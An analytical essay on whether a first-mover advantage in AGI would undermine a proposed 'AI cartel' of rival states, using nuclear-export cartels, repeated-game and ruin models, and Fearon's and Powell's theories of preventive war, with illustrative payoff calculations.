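# First-mover advantage in AGI and the stability of AI agreements between rival states

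## The AI cartel proposal and the assumption it rests on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or surpasses people at most cognitive work. Forecasters disagree about when a company or a state will build it, but the United States and China already compete over AI as a source of national power. A state's first-mover advantage is what it gains by reaching a capability before its rivals. That advantage can be small and gone within months, or large and permanent. Rivals have room to bargain over common rules if they expect the advantage to be small, but may not if they expect it to be permanent.

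In September 2025 the arms-control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe proposed one such set of rules. Their chapter appeared in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, a collection from the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, and Perry World House, a center at the University of Pennsylvania. Vaynman and Volpe called for an "AI cartel", a small group of leading AI states and companies that would set common rules, enforce them on its own members and impose stricter ones on outsiders. They added in a footnote that the cartel becomes possible only if being first to AGI does not give any single state "massive preemptive advantages to eliminate adversaries".

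### Cartels, from markets to arms

In economics, a cartel is a group of independent producers who agree not to compete, usually by fixing prices or dividing up output. The members have to settle who gets what, stop one another from cheating and keep newcomers out. Cheating is the best-known problem, since each member earns more by quietly underselling the others while they hold to the agreed price. According to *What determines cartel success?*, a survey of the research, cheating or poor monitoring occasionally breaks cartels up, but the entry of new producers and the need to adjust the deal when economic conditions change are bigger challenges. New producers appear and conditions change quickly in AI, which is discouraging for a cartel there.

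The cartel idea was extended to arms through the trade in nuclear technology. In the 1970s more countries were exporting reactors, and some began exporting complete fuel-cycle facilities, including the enrichment and reprocessing plants that can also make material for bombs. Exporters won customers by relaxing the safeguards they demanded. *Nuclear proliferation. II. Monopoly or cartel*, published in *Foreign Policy* after the 1973 oil crisis, argued that monopoly had never been an option, even for the United States. It proposed that a cartel of exporters could control sales of the dangerous plants and make an independent weapons program more expensive, but warned of strong political objections and some risk that countries would develop the technology themselves.

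Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, uses the same mechanism to explain the spread of nuclear weapons. When suppliers form a cartel, fewer countries can get what they need for a bomb. Without a cartel, buyers can play suppliers off against each other, and a buyer choosing four of ten possible suppliers to compete has 210 combinations available. The great powers police this market. In Gheorghe's theory, they do it best when there is only one great power and worst when there are several, and intense rivalry makes them less effective. Her count of new nuclear states loosely fits this pattern: seven between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and from 1991 to 2014 one state that built the bomb and one that gave it up.

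Vaynman and Volpe most often return to the model of the exporters' club that emerged, the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its main members, including the United States, Russia and France, coordinated their rules for civilian nuclear exports and put tighter restrictions on nonmembers. India could not buy sensitive technology until it won a contested exemption in 2008. In *Article Review Forum 68*, Maddux and Macdonald (2017) recount an earlier argument by Vaynman and Andrew Coe that Washington and Moscow colluded against proliferation to share the burden of enforcement and avoid being exploited by each other.

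Joining an AI cartel would require much more of a rival state than joining the nuclear club, because the cartel would restrict how members build their own weapons rather than what they sell to others.

### What the cartel would regulate

The cartel would regulate how states put AI into weapons, but it would not limit AGI or AI research. Vaynman and Volpe think such limits are hopeless because civilian and military AI look so alike that inspectors could not tell them apart without seeing secrets no state will show. The rules they propose aim for what they call distinguishability, which means that an observer should be able to tell a military system from its civilian counterpart. States that can see what their rivals are arming themselves with have less need for deception, and they can still negotiate limits on particular weapons later.

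The proposal's best precedent comes from long-range missiles and space rockets, which the United States and the Soviet Union deployed in much the same way in the 1960s. By the 1970s their militaries had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos to survive an attack, while their space authorities kept liquid-fueled rockets above ground because they cared about payload. Observers could now tell the two apart, though neither choice had been made for that purpose, and the cartel would create similar differences deliberately.

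Vaynman and Volpe leave the rules to future study but offer examples. Members could embed a cryptographic watermark in every military AI system. They could require special chips for military use, or development networks with no connection to civilian ones. Military systems, unlike civilian products, might also have to reason in steps that a human auditor can follow. Members would audit one another's systems and monitor development sites. Outsiders who wanted advanced military AI or a security guarantee from a member would have to accept the same standards, much as buyers of civilian nuclear technology accept safeguards. Vaynman and Volpe expect the markings to become difficult to remove if this starts early enough.

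A watermark shows that a system is military, but a state could cheat by leaving it off, so an unmarked system is not necessarily civilian. The scheme therefore relies heavily on audits, which the paper describes as very hard for AI in general.

Vaynman and Volpe reject two simpler alternatives to a cartel. The first is for one dominant state to write the rules alone. They think AI development is too widely spread for that and lacks the kind of choke points that rare materials or specialized factories create. They cite the American restrictions on advanced chips, which did not stop the Chinese company DeepSeek from building competitive models. But advanced chips do come from specialized factories, and Washington restricted them for that reason, so the example also counts against their claim. The second alternative is a joint American and Chinese regime modeled on Soviet-American cooperation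 over nuclear weapons. They think too many other players matter for that to work, including the European Union, and that private companies may shape how states deploy AI as much as governments do.

This second argument is in tension with the nuclear theory they draw on, since more members make the cartel harder to run as well as more necessary. They want a cartel because the field has several powers, but Gheorghe expects market regulation to work worst when several powers are in sharp rivalry.

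The companies would have to come along too, and here the proposal relies on commercial self-interest. Vaynman and Volpe find three motives in older regimes:

- Certified goods can fetch a premium. Wood with the Forest Stewardship Council's label sells for more, and large retailers insist on it.
- Staying out can cost more than joining. American chemical companies faced possible losses of $600 million a year if they ended up outside the markets that the Chemical Weapons Convention regulates.
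- Governments can supply what firms cannot build for themselves. In the Kimberley Process, which certifies diamonds, states provide customs checks and share information across 86 countries.

Governments are major buyers of AI and can make compliance a condition of purchase, so the first two motives plausibly apply here too. They apply most strongly to a company whose military contracts are large relative to its civilian business.

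### The conditions in the footnote

The cartel proposal assumes that members will mostly keep their word. Vaynman and Volpe concede in footnote 25 that competing states will have incentives to cheat on any agreement, and they give two conditions for keeping those incentives tolerable. First, the period in which a leader can keep an advantage secret must be short, because a longer one makes cheating more attractive. Second, the advantage from cheating must be limited, because a large advantage that a state can apply quickly makes an agreement too dangerous for anyone to sign.

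The danger they describe is breakout, which means breaking an agreement, openly or in secret, to gain a lead before the others can respond. Nuclear specialists mostly use the word for states trying to get their first bomb. For example, a brief from the Quincy Institute, an American foreign-policy think tank, describes efforts to keep "new weapons-seekers from breaking out". In AI, the state that breaks out would more likely be a leading member of the cartel.

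Vaynman and Volpe use these two conditions to derive three assumptions that an AI cartel needs. The first is that developing AGI before others would not let a single state eliminate its adversaries. The other two are narrower. One is that blurring the line between military and civilian versions of a weapon that used to be easy to recognize would not bring significant or lasting security gains. The other is that the rules would not force companies to reveal private information that would weaken a participant's wider strategic position. Vaynman and Volpe write that a significant change in any of these could make the incentive to cheat too high for anyone to agree to cooperate.

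In the main text they give two reasons to expect the AGI assumption to hold. First, they expect the major powers to reach important AI milestones without a substantial gap between them, so that no one has time to remake the international order. Second, they think a temporary leader would be quite uncertain about how large its lead was and how long it would last, which should discourage drastic action. Their evidence, from early 2025, is that export controls had not stopped China from approaching technical parity, as DeepSeek illustrated. They add that breakthroughs should stay fairly visible, because private companies lead the field and have commercial reasons to publicize their work.

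These premises support the assumption but don't prove it. A short lead is harmless only if its holder cannot do much with it. A two-month lead would be long enough for a state with a weapon that could disarm its opponent in a week. Uncertainty may restrain a leading state that doubts its own position, but a trailing state that cannot tell how far behind it is may fear the worst. Karl Mueller, who wrote the chapter on preventing attacks in the same collection, thinks leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than the actual rate of progress.

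The definition of AGI also matters. Vaynman and Volpe define it as highly autonomous AI that matches or surpasses humans across most economically valuable work, and they expect it in the early to mid-2030s. Mueller's definition also requires a capacity for autonomous self-improvement. If AGI has that capacity, a lead of a few months may grow after the first state reaches AGI, and near-parity in today's models is weaker evidence of how close rival states will be then.

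### Profitable, useful or decisive

People who call AGI a race worth winning can mean very different things. The mildest claim is that being first is profitable because the leader gets customers, investment and perhaps faster growth. An agreement can easily survive this, since cartels form among firms that want profits, and the case for corporate participation depends on there being profits to protect.

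A stronger claim is that being first is militarily useful. Vaynman and Volpe accept it, and assume that AGI would improve defense planning, weapon design and decisions on the battlefield. Others put it more forcefully. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, expects AI to reorder the factors that determine global military power. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from the premise that AI could significantly amplify a state's power, and see this as the reason the United States and China are investing so heavily. If they are right, each side will bargain hard and watch the other closely. That alone does not make agreement impossible. The United States and the Soviet Union both considered nuclear arms important, and they still signed the START treaty in 1991 to limit them.

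The cartel would fail if being first to AGI let a state eliminate its rivals, meaning end their ability to resist or retaliate, whether by conquest, disarmament or lasting subordination. Writers on AI call a lead large enough to dominate all rivals a decisive strategic advantage. Mueller lists the capabilities that advocates of AGI have in mind, including offensive military and cyber power that other states cannot defend against, defenses that could stop a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating an adversary's political system.

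Even a large military advantage from AGI would not by itself let a state eliminate its rivals. The main obstacle is a secure second strike, meaning nuclear forces that can retaliate even after a surprise attack. James Fearon, who wrote the collection's chapter on nuclear deterrence, observes that an amazing defense industry gives a state no great ability to take over, or even coerce, a country like North Korea. He concludes that neither new weapons nor higher productivity lets a state take control of a nuclear state's territory or government by force. Whether AGI could change that depends on facts about submarines, missiles and command systems, and no general argument about how powerful AI will be can settle it.

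The cartel's key condition uses the word "preemptive," which strictly describes a strike that a state launches because it believes its rival is about to attack. A preventive strike is one that a state launches because it expects its rival to be stronger later. A state that used AGI to disarm its rivals before they caught up would be acting preventively, or out of ambition. A lagging state that bombed the leader's data centers to stop it from reaching AGI would also be acting preventively. Mueller considers preventive attack the path to war most relevant to the AGI race, and he uses the term broadly enough to cover sabotage, cyberattacks and assassination. A merely preventive war is usually unlawful, while a preemptive one may be lawful.

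### Why other agreements need the same condition

The pact covers watermarks on weapons, but its success depends on what AGI can do because it leaves the race to AGI open. A member could mark every drone, pass every audit and still win outright through a breakthrough in a commercial laboratory that the rules did not cover. The other members would have opened their military systems to inspection without gaining any protection. The threat of expulsion from the pact would not deter the winner, since exclusion hurts only a state that still needs the others.

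An agreement to pause faces the problem more directly, because it forbids the development that would bring the advantage. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt, mainly because of the fear that developers will lose control of AI and that it will take over. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* puts such a halt into legal form, drawing on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and START, and its preamble warns of "the deaths of all people". If that warning is right, the first mover dies with everyone else, and a government that believed it would have no reason to break the agreement. But a government that thought it could control the system would see that its rivals had stopped and that it could now get there first more easily. If being first is decisive, that is worth nearly any risk of getting caught.

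Nonproliferation pacts seem safer because members keep the technology and cooperate only to deny it to others, but they leave members vulnerable to each other. Fearon suggests that the leading AI states may share an interest in keeping AGI-assisted chemical and biological weapons away from individuals and small groups, just as the superpowers came to share an interest in nuclear nonproliferation. But a state that expects another member to reach AGI first and disarm it has little reason to use money and goodwill to police third parties, and may do better by arming its friends.

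## Why a cartel fails when cheating can eliminate the other members

No outside authority would enforce an AI cartel, just as no court enforces a price-fixing cartel. Members keep to the rules only while they would lose more than they gain by breaking them. Most of that loss comes later, when the other members retaliate, so the agreement depends on those members still being able to retaliate.

### How repeated dealing sustains cooperation

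Game theorists usually start from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two states each decide whether to keep an agreement or cheat. Each does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both keep the agreement than if they both cheat. If they face this choice only once, both cheat.

Repeated interaction gives rival states a reason to cooperate. Suppose a state gets a payoff of c in every period in which both cooperate. If it cheats, it gets a larger payoff, t, for one period, until its rival notices. After that both race, and each gets a smaller payoff, p, in every later period. Each state values a payoff next period at δ times the same payoff now, where δ is between 0 and 1.

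Cooperating for ever is worth c + δc + δ²c and so on, which adds up to c/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth t + δp/(1 − δ). Cooperation holds if it is worth at least as much as cheating, which happens when

δ ≥ (t − c) / (t − p).

With c = 3, t = 5 and p = 1, the threshold is 0.5. A state with a δ of 0.9 values cooperation at 30 and cheating at 14, so it keeps the agreement. These payoffs and all those that follow are illustrative, because nobody has measured what an AI agreement would be worth to the United States or China.

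The general version of this result is the folk theorem. As the economists Beviá, Corchón and Yasuda summarise it in *Firms not only produce and collude…. They kill each other…*, when firms are patient, any payoff above the lowest level rivals can force on a firm can arise in equilibrium. These payoffs include full collusion but also much worse outcomes. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two AI powers that agree to pause and finds that both sides racing for ever remains an equilibrium, so patience makes cooperation possible, but the states still have to settle on it.

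The folk theorem also assumes that the players stay in the game indefinitely. But firms can go bankrupt, and a state that loses the race to AGI might no longer be able to resist the winner.

### What happens when cheating can remove the rival

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that an arms-control deal around superintelligence would be extremely unstable because "'breakout' is too easy". The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes him alongside the commentator Hunter Ash, who argues that a state that has refrained from building AGI cannot retaliate once its rival turns one on. Ash overlooks the nuclear missiles that such a state may still have, but he identifies the weak point of the repeated game, which is that the threat of punishment deters cheating only if the other members can still carry it out.

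The model can show how easy is too easy. Suppose that cheating eliminates the rival with probability q, and that the cheater then earns w in every later period. With probability 1 − q the attempt fails and both sides race for ever, as before. Cheating is now worth t + δ[qw + (1 − q)p]/(1 − δ). Setting that equal to the value of cooperation and solving for q gives

q* = [c − (1 − δ)t − δp] / [δ(w − p)].

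The threshold q* is the highest chance of elimination at which cooperation survives. If the winner earns 10 per period and δ is 0.9, the numerator is 3 − 0.5 − 0.9 = 1.6, the denominator is 8.1, and q* is about 0.20. Cheating is therefore worthwhile once the chance of eliminating the other members exceeds about one in five, even though cooperation would be worth more than twice as much as cheating if elimination were impossible.

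Making the parties care more about the future, the usual remedy for cheating, achieves little here. As δ approaches 1, q* rises only to (c − p)/(w − p), which is 0.22. In an ordinary cartel, the gain from cheating lasts one period while the punishment lasts forever, so a patient enough member always loses more than it gains by cheating. When cheating eliminates the other members, the gain lasts forever too. Raising δ to 0.99 increases the value of cooperation from 30 to 300, but it also increases the expected payoff for a cheater sure of success from 95 to 995.

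Besides considering what it could win by cheating, each state may fear that its rival will cheat and eliminate it. Suppose that each period of cooperation carries a 5% chance of elimination, and that elimination is worth zero. At a δ of 0.9, the average value of cooperation falls from 3 per period to (1 − δ)c/(1 − 0.95δ), or about 2.07. The highest chance of successful cheating that the agreement can tolerate, q*, then falls from one in five to about one in twelve (0.08).

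Patience makes this worse. At a 5% risk per period, the cooperating state has a 64% chance of losing everything within 20 periods, and the more it cares about those later periods, the less cooperation is worth to it. Above a δ of about 0.97, it would rather cheat even if it had no chance of eliminating anyone. This assumes that an open race is safer than the agreement, which may be false. If racing carries the same 5% risk, q* is 0.11 at a δ of 0.9 and 0.03 at a δ of 0.99, so patience still weakens the agreement.

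The model assumes two identical states with fixed payoffs. It also assumes the 5% fear, although in reality a state's fear would depend on how tempted to cheat it thinks its rival is. The victim always discovers cheating after one period, while real inspectors may take longer or miss it. The states cannot renegotiate or offer each other compensation. The model also assumes that AGI poses no danger to its own builder, though *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* argues that a high enough risk of losing control of it would make mutual restraint stable. Given these simplifications, the formula is best used to see which quantities matter and the direction of their effects.

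### What economists have proved about rivals who can be ruined

Formal work on this problem began with *On Games of Survival* (Milnor and Shapley, 1956), which analyzes two gamblers with limited money who repeat the same game until one of them goes broke. Whatever one wins the other loses, so they have nothing to gain by cooperating. *Repeated two-player games with ruin* (Rubinstein and Rosenthal, 1984) belongs to the same line of work. *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?* (Wiseman, 2016) describes the players in these games as starting with a stock of capital, adding their gains and losses to it, and dropping out if it falls below zero. The goal is to ruin the opponent. This fits states that want to destroy each other, but it leaves out the shared gains that would lead rivals to form an AI cartel.

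Wiseman's own paper, published in *Econometrica* in 2017, restores those gains by letting firms profit from collusion. Each firm also has a financial strength that everyone can see and that changes partly by chance. Any firm can start a price war and keep it up until either it or its rivals go bankrupt, and a stronger firm is more likely to survive. Wiseman gives the example of Cornelius Vanderbilt's Union Line, which fought for steamboat passengers between New Jersey and Manhattan from 1824 to 1826. At one point it charged no fare and offered a free dinner, and its poorer competitor eventually collapsed.

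Wiseman proves that if no new firms can enter and the firms are patient enough, every equilibrium has a price war that starts almost at once and lasts until at most one firm remains. This reverses the folk theorem when rivals can be eliminated. The result requires that a firm at its strongest, facing rivals at their weakest, expect more from a war than from an equal share of the cartel's profits. If a monopolist would earn as much as the whole cartel, two firms meet this condition when the stronger one has a better than even chance of winning. In the simple model above, q* also approaches 0.5 as the players become more patient, if failure is worth nothing (p = 0) and cooperation gives each side half the prize (c = w/2).

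Firms have a reason to fight because their relative strength changes. A firm at its peak knows that it will probably weaken and that its rival could then attack. To avoid a war, the weaker firm would promise the stronger one most of the future profits, but it would stop paying once it became strong. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides prefer fails because one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it. In bargaining models of war, the same problem leads states to fight.

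Wiseman also describes a 1997 model by Kawakami and Yoshida that is closer to the worst fears about AGI. In their market, whichever firm undercuts the other first is certain to win the price war (q = 1 in the simple model). Firms that are patient relative to the length of the war cannot collude, because each wants to move first.

Beviá and colleagues reach a related result by considering the outputs at which no firm can ruin another without also ruining itself. When two firms are very patient, and under a technical condition that stops outputs from shrinking to nothing too quickly, an equilibrium can sustain only these outputs. At any others, one firm can bankrupt its rival and collect monopoly profits for ever, which outweigh the cost of the attack. Their 2020 paper, *Oligopolistic equilibrium and financial constraints*, also finds that predation becomes more likely as firms put more weight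 on the future.

The political scientist Robert Powell argued in 1991 that cooperation between states depends on how much they would lose by using force. If they would lose little, a state that gains more than its partner today can use that advantage to attack later, so the partner will not let it have the larger gain. If they would lose a lot, the partner can ignore the difference. Garfinkel and Skaperdas showed in 2000 that states may fight even if neither has misjudged the other or lacks information. According to Gan's summary, this is because an advantage won today also brings benefits later. A longer future can therefore make conflict more attractive, as it does in the simple model when the prize is permanent.

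### How well the results fit states

Wiseman thinks his model applies "very naturally" to countries that fight over productive resources as their military strength varies. This is plausible for some of his assumptions, since military strength varies and rivals worry about being overtaken. He suspects that the result would hold even if firms could not see one another's strength, which matters for AI because a laboratory's best systems may be secret. He also finds that a firm with a permanent advantage would still want to start a war when that advantage was greatest, so a stable American or Chinese lead would not remove the problem.

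The assumption that every firm can be ruined is much harder to transfer to states. In Wiseman's model, even the weakest firm has some chance of bankrupting the strongest. He notes an exception in the Joint Executive Committee, a railroad cartel of the 1880s. When a member went bankrupt, the courts relieved it of most of its fixed costs and told it to cut prices to win business. A price war therefore could not eliminate any member, so the usual repeated-game reasoning applies. Nuclear weapons may have the same effect on states. If neither side can destroy the other's ability to retaliate, q is close to zero and patience supports the agreement as usual.

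Losing a price war also does limited harm. At worst, a bankrupt firm in these models earns nothing from then on, and its managers can find other jobs. A state that tries and fails to disarm a nuclear power could lose its cities. Powell's argument accounts for such losses, since nuclear retaliation is what makes force so damaging to the state that uses it. The simple model can also account for them by giving failure a large negative payoff. The table shows how this and other changes affect q*.

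| Change to the model | q* when δ = 0.9 | q* when δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| None: the winner earns 10 for ever | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| The winner earns only 5 for ever | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| The winner earns 10 for ten periods, then 1 | 0.30 | Holds even if success is certain |
| A failed attempt brings −50 per period instead of 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Each period of cooperation carries a 5% risk of elimination (an open race carries none) | 0.08 | Fails even if success is impossible |

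With retaliation this severe, a state would need to be at least 88% sure of success for cheating to be worthwhile. The figure rises towards 100% as the retaliation gets worse. Between nuclear powers, AGI would therefore undo the agreement only if the leading state believed it could disarm its rival almost without fail, not just gain a modest military advantage.

### Partial and temporary victories

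A state that cheats may weaken its rival without eliminating it. The rival might lose its influence abroad but keep its government and enough missiles to be dangerous. The winner then earns less because it must keep guarding against a hostile rival. At a δ of 0.9, q* more than doubles if the winner earns 5 per period instead of 10. If the winner earns less than about 2.8, which is slightly less than it would earn by cooperating, even certain success would not justify cheating.

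A temporary victory is less dangerous still. In the third row of the table, the winner gets the full prize for ten periods, after which its rival recovers and both race. At a δ of 0.9, this helps only a little. At 0.99, the agreement is safe even when cheating is certain to succeed, because the long future of racing outweighs ten good periods. Patience works here as it does in the folk theorem. It fails elsewhere in the model because the gain from cheating is permanent. If the prize is temporary and finite, a sufficiently patient state won't cheat to get it.

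The ten periods in the table are how long the winner benefits from its victory. That may be much longer than its technical lead lasts, since even a brief lead could be enough to disarm a rival permanently.

Small gains from cheating can also accumulate. Wiseman shows this in a model of price competition where all customers buy from the cheapest seller. He assumes that higher profits today make a firm stronger tomorrow, and that bankruptcy in any one period is unlikely. Patient firms then compete profits down to nearly zero as long as at least two of them remain. Slightly undercutting a rival brings only a brief gain in the usual model, but here it improves a firm's odds in every later contest. Cheating on an AI agreement could work the same way if the extra progress helps a laboratory do its next round of research. Members would then have to take minor violations seriously, even when no single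 violation could eliminate them.

### Third parties that could punish the winner

An AI cartel would probably have more than two members, so eliminating one would leave others to respond. Beviá and colleagues show that two patient firms can sustain only outputs at which neither can safely ruin the other, but that this result does not hold for three firms. Three firms can collude if each expects the removal of one to lead to cut-throat competition between the remaining two, because an attacker would then earn less than it did in the cartel.

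This threat works among states only if the survivors would want to fight. Economists test such threats by asking whether the players would still carry them out when the time came. In the three-firm case, the two remaining firms would, because once competition is cut-throat, neither gains by being the only one to stop. But a third state that had just watched the winner disarm a great power might reason differently. Fear of being next would give it a motive to resist, but it would also face a much stronger opponent and might prefer to settle.

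The remaining members must also be beyond the cheater's reach. Suppose a leader has a 40% chance of disarming each of two rivals. If the two attempts are independent, it has only a 16% chance of disarming both, which is below the 20% that the two-state agreement could tolerate. But if one breakthrough, such as a way of finding every submarine, would work against both, the chance stays at 40% and the extra member adds no safety. Most accounts of a decisive strategic advantage describe a lead over everyone, which is the second case.

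Even among firms, adding members does not consistently make a cartel more stable. Each new member makes a price war harder to win, but it also shrinks everyone's share of the cartel's profits, which raises the temptation to undercut. Wiseman describes one example in which two or three firms can collude but four cannot, and another in which two or four can but three cannot. These formal results give no general reason to expect a broader cartel to be more stable, though Vaynman and Volpe may be right to want one because many states and companies matter.

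### A prize that may be worth less than it seems

Everything above assumes that the winner gets more from ruling alone than from sharing, which may not be true. In Wiseman's example, two firms are at opposite ends of a street, and customers prefer the nearer one. Together the firms earn twice what either could earn alone, so a price war isn't worthwhile, however likely a firm is to win it. Two advanced economies that trade with and learn from each other could be in a similar position, with each getting more from a prosperous rival than from a conquered one. This argument is weaker for AGI than for ordinary goods, because a state with AGI might be able to produce much of what it used to buy.

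The winner may also face new rivals. In *Duopoly with Both Ruin and Entry* (Rosenthal and Spady, 1989), a new firm immediately replaces any firm that goes bankrupt. This makes ruining a competitor less attractive, because the replacement may be harder to deal with. Wiseman shows that the possibility of entry can even hold a cartel together. A newcomer might take its chances against a single monopolist, but several established firms can jointly threaten a price war that it would almost surely lose. This result is surprising because new producers have historically been one of the main reasons cartels broke up. AI leaders may likewise have a reason to keep each other around, since together they could hold back later entrants that neither could hold back alone. A winner whose AGI could easily suppress every newcomer would not need that help.

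Rapid economic growth would not by itself determine whether an agreement holds. Wiseman finds that a growing market has much the same effect as greater patience. It makes the losses from a price war small relative to the winner's future profits, but it also makes the one-time gain from undercutting small relative to the cartel's future profits. If AGI raised the value of cooperation and victory in the same proportion, q* would stay about the same, but it would fall if most of the growth went to a state that ruled alone.

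Members could also make cooperation worth more to the state most tempted to leave. Wiseman gives an example in which two firms cannot collude if they always split profits equally, but can if the stronger firm takes 90 percent whenever their strength differs. In another, the firms collude when they are equally strong and fight as soon as one pulls ahead. Both examples require the firms to be somewhat impatient, because very patient firms that meet his condition for war will fight however they split profits. The examples suggest that an AI cartel with identical rules for everyone could work while its members were equally strong and then fail when one took a clear lead.

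A modest prize for victory protects the agreement only if the other members know that it is modest. A government may not want to dominate anyone, but its rivals have to guess whether that is so and what the next government will want. If they guess that it values victory at 10 when the true figure is 3, they will still fear elimination and so value cooperation less. This problem could be worst for the members that are furthest behind. Rosenthal and Spady find that firms close to ruin have little to lose by playing aggressively, which in turn makes them attractive targets.

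## How fear of a rival's lead can cause an attack

The states discussed so far cheat because they want what victory would bring. Fear can have the same effect. A government with no wish to dominate anyone may attack because it expects its rival to attack or to become too strong to resist.

### How fear of attack feeds on itself

The economist Thomas Schelling described this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A householder hears a noise at night, takes a gun downstairs and meets a burglar who is also armed. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the householder may think the burglar is about to shoot, and the burglar may think the householder thinks so. Either may then decide it is safer to fire first. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

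A small fear of attack can grow until it causes one. Suppose that neither of two governments knows how nervous the other is. One government in ten would attack regardless of the risk it faced. Another one in ten would attack if it thought its rival was at least 10% likely to attack, another if it thought the risk was at least 20%, and so on up to 90%. Each government starts with a 10% chance that its rival would attack regardless. But a rival in the 10% group would make the same calculation and attack too, so the risk is really 20%. That is enough for the 20% group to attack, which raises the risk to 30%, and the process continues until every government attacks, although nine in ten would have kept the peace if they had felt safe. If the second group had needed a risk of 15% before attacking, the process would have stopped at once.

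Robert Powell argued in 1989 that no such spiral arises between rational adversaries. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), finds it farfetched that two states would fail to avoid war by talking if neither wanted to attack unless the other did. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes nuclear deterrence as a game of this kind, called a stag hunt. If both sides can safely retaliate, mutual restraint and mutual attack are both stable, but both sides prefer restraint. Talking would help less in the example above, because a government that intends to attack anyway will also claim to be peaceful.

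### When striking first leaves no room for a bargain

Fearon is more concerned with states that would attack even if they felt safe. He compares them to two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back. Both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but neither can believe the other's promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings don't help, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate.

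Fearon's model shows how large the advantage of striking first must be to cause an attack. States A and B divide something worth 1, with A getting x and B getting 1 − x. A wins a war with probability p_f if it strikes first and p_s if B does. The winner takes everything, but the war reduces A's payoff by c_A and B's by c_B.

If A attacks, it can expect p_f − c_A, so it keeps the peace only if x is at least that much. If B attacks, it can expect 1 − p_s − c_B, so it keeps the peace only if A's share is no more than p_s + c_B. Some value of x satisfies both states only if

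p_f − p_s ≤ c_A + c_B.

In words, the advantage of striking first must be no larger than the combined costs of war.

Suppose A's chance of winning a war is 0.6 if it strikes first (p_f) and 0.4 if B does (p_s), and each side loses 0.15 by fighting. A will accept any share of at least 0.45, and B will let A have up to 0.55, so any split in that range can keep the peace. If striking first made no difference and each side had an even chance, the range would run from 0.35 to 0.65. Even this modest first-strike advantage removes two-thirds of the possible bargains.

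If p_f is 0.9 and p_s is 0.1, each side wants at least 0.75 of the total, so no division satisfies both. Both would still prefer an even split to a war in which they attacked at the same time and could each expect only 0.35, but neither could trust the other to respect the split.

Raising the expected damage from war can make a bargain possible again. Striking first cannot raise a state's probability of winning by more than 1, so a bargain always exists once the combined expected damage to both sides exceeds the value of what is in dispute. Nuclear retaliation can easily do that much damage. If it would do an attacker damage equal to ten times the value at stake, a 2.5% chance of retaliation adds 0.25 of that value to each side's expected damage, which is just enough to make peace possible in the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

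The costs in this condition are those each state expects to bear if it attacks. A technology that could destroy the victim's missiles would therefore make peace harder, because it would both improve the attacker's odds and reduce its costs.

Other kinds of offensive advantage are less dangerous. Fearon finds that if attacking takes fewer resources than defending, the range of bargains narrows but does not disappear. If new weapons make both total victory and total defeat more likely, war may become less attractive, because states that care most about survival will not want to risk defeat. So AGI could make wars more decisive without making them more likely.

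Fearon also doubts that a first-strike advantage has often caused war by itself. Many European leaders in July 1914 apparently held extreme views about the value of attacking first, but he does not find them reasoning that one side would want to attack whatever the settlement. Their countries had been at peace with the same weapons before that summer. He thinks first-strike advantages more often aggravate other causes of war by leaving fewer acceptable bargains. This history is less reassuring for AGI, because AGI could change the odds before governments had any experience of living with it.

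### Why a rising state cannot promise restraint

A state may also attack because its rival will be stronger later, even if striking first today brings no advantage. Fearon and Powell both explain such preventive wars as a commitment problem.

In Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, the setup is again a division of benefits worth 1, but the states now divide them in every period. Suppose A would win a war today with probability p, but from the next period onward would win with probability p + Δ. War destroys a share d of the benefits. If B fights now, it can expect (1 − p)(1 − d) per period. If it waits, A will be able to demand (p + Δ)(1 − d), which is what A could then get by fighting, and B will have to live on the rest. When the states are patient enough for the later periods to dominate, B attacks now if

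Δ(1 − d) > d.

Suppose that war destroys a tenth of the benefits and that A's chance of winning is about to rise from 50% to 95%. B can expect 0.45 per period if it fights now and only 0.145 if it waits. A would also lose from the war, so it would like to promise B a generous share forever. But B attacks because it knows that A could demand more once it was strong, and that nobody could make A keep the promise.

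Fearon argues that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept. B can therefore have a reason to attack even if it never expects an attack from A, understands A correctly, and does not think A unusually greedy. His example is Austria-Hungary and Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared that a stronger Russia would press its interests in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint to avoid a war, but the promise would have been so clearly unenforceable that it was not worth making. Fearon does not think this alone caused the war, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way, but he thinks it made them more willing to risk war.

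A state on the verge of AGI would face the same problem. It could promise to share the benefits and leave its rivals' governments alone, but by the time it had to keep those promises, its rivals could no longer enforce them. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and describes commitment problems as an especially important source of danger before one state develops it. An AI cartel would not remove this danger, because membership is also a promise about how a state will behave once it is stronger.

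Nuclear weapons can prevent the attack by making war more destructive. In Powell's condition, B attacks only if d, the share of what the states are dividing that war would destroy, is less than Δ/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the shift in A's odds. Since Δ cannot exceed 1, B will not attack if war would destroy half or more, no matter how quickly A is rising. With a shift of 0.45, as in the example, B will not attack if war would destroy at least 31%.

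This assumes that war would be just as destructive after the shift. But if AGI let A disarm B with little destruction next year, B could expect nothing from waiting, and even a ruinous war now might seem better. If B has an even chance of winning a war today that destroys 90% of the benefits, it can still expect 5% of them in each period. Powell's model may overstate the temptation to attack here, because it assumes that a state can get no less than zero from war. A government that expected nuclear war to be worse than subordination would wait and submit. Peace would then depend on how bad B thought subordination would be.

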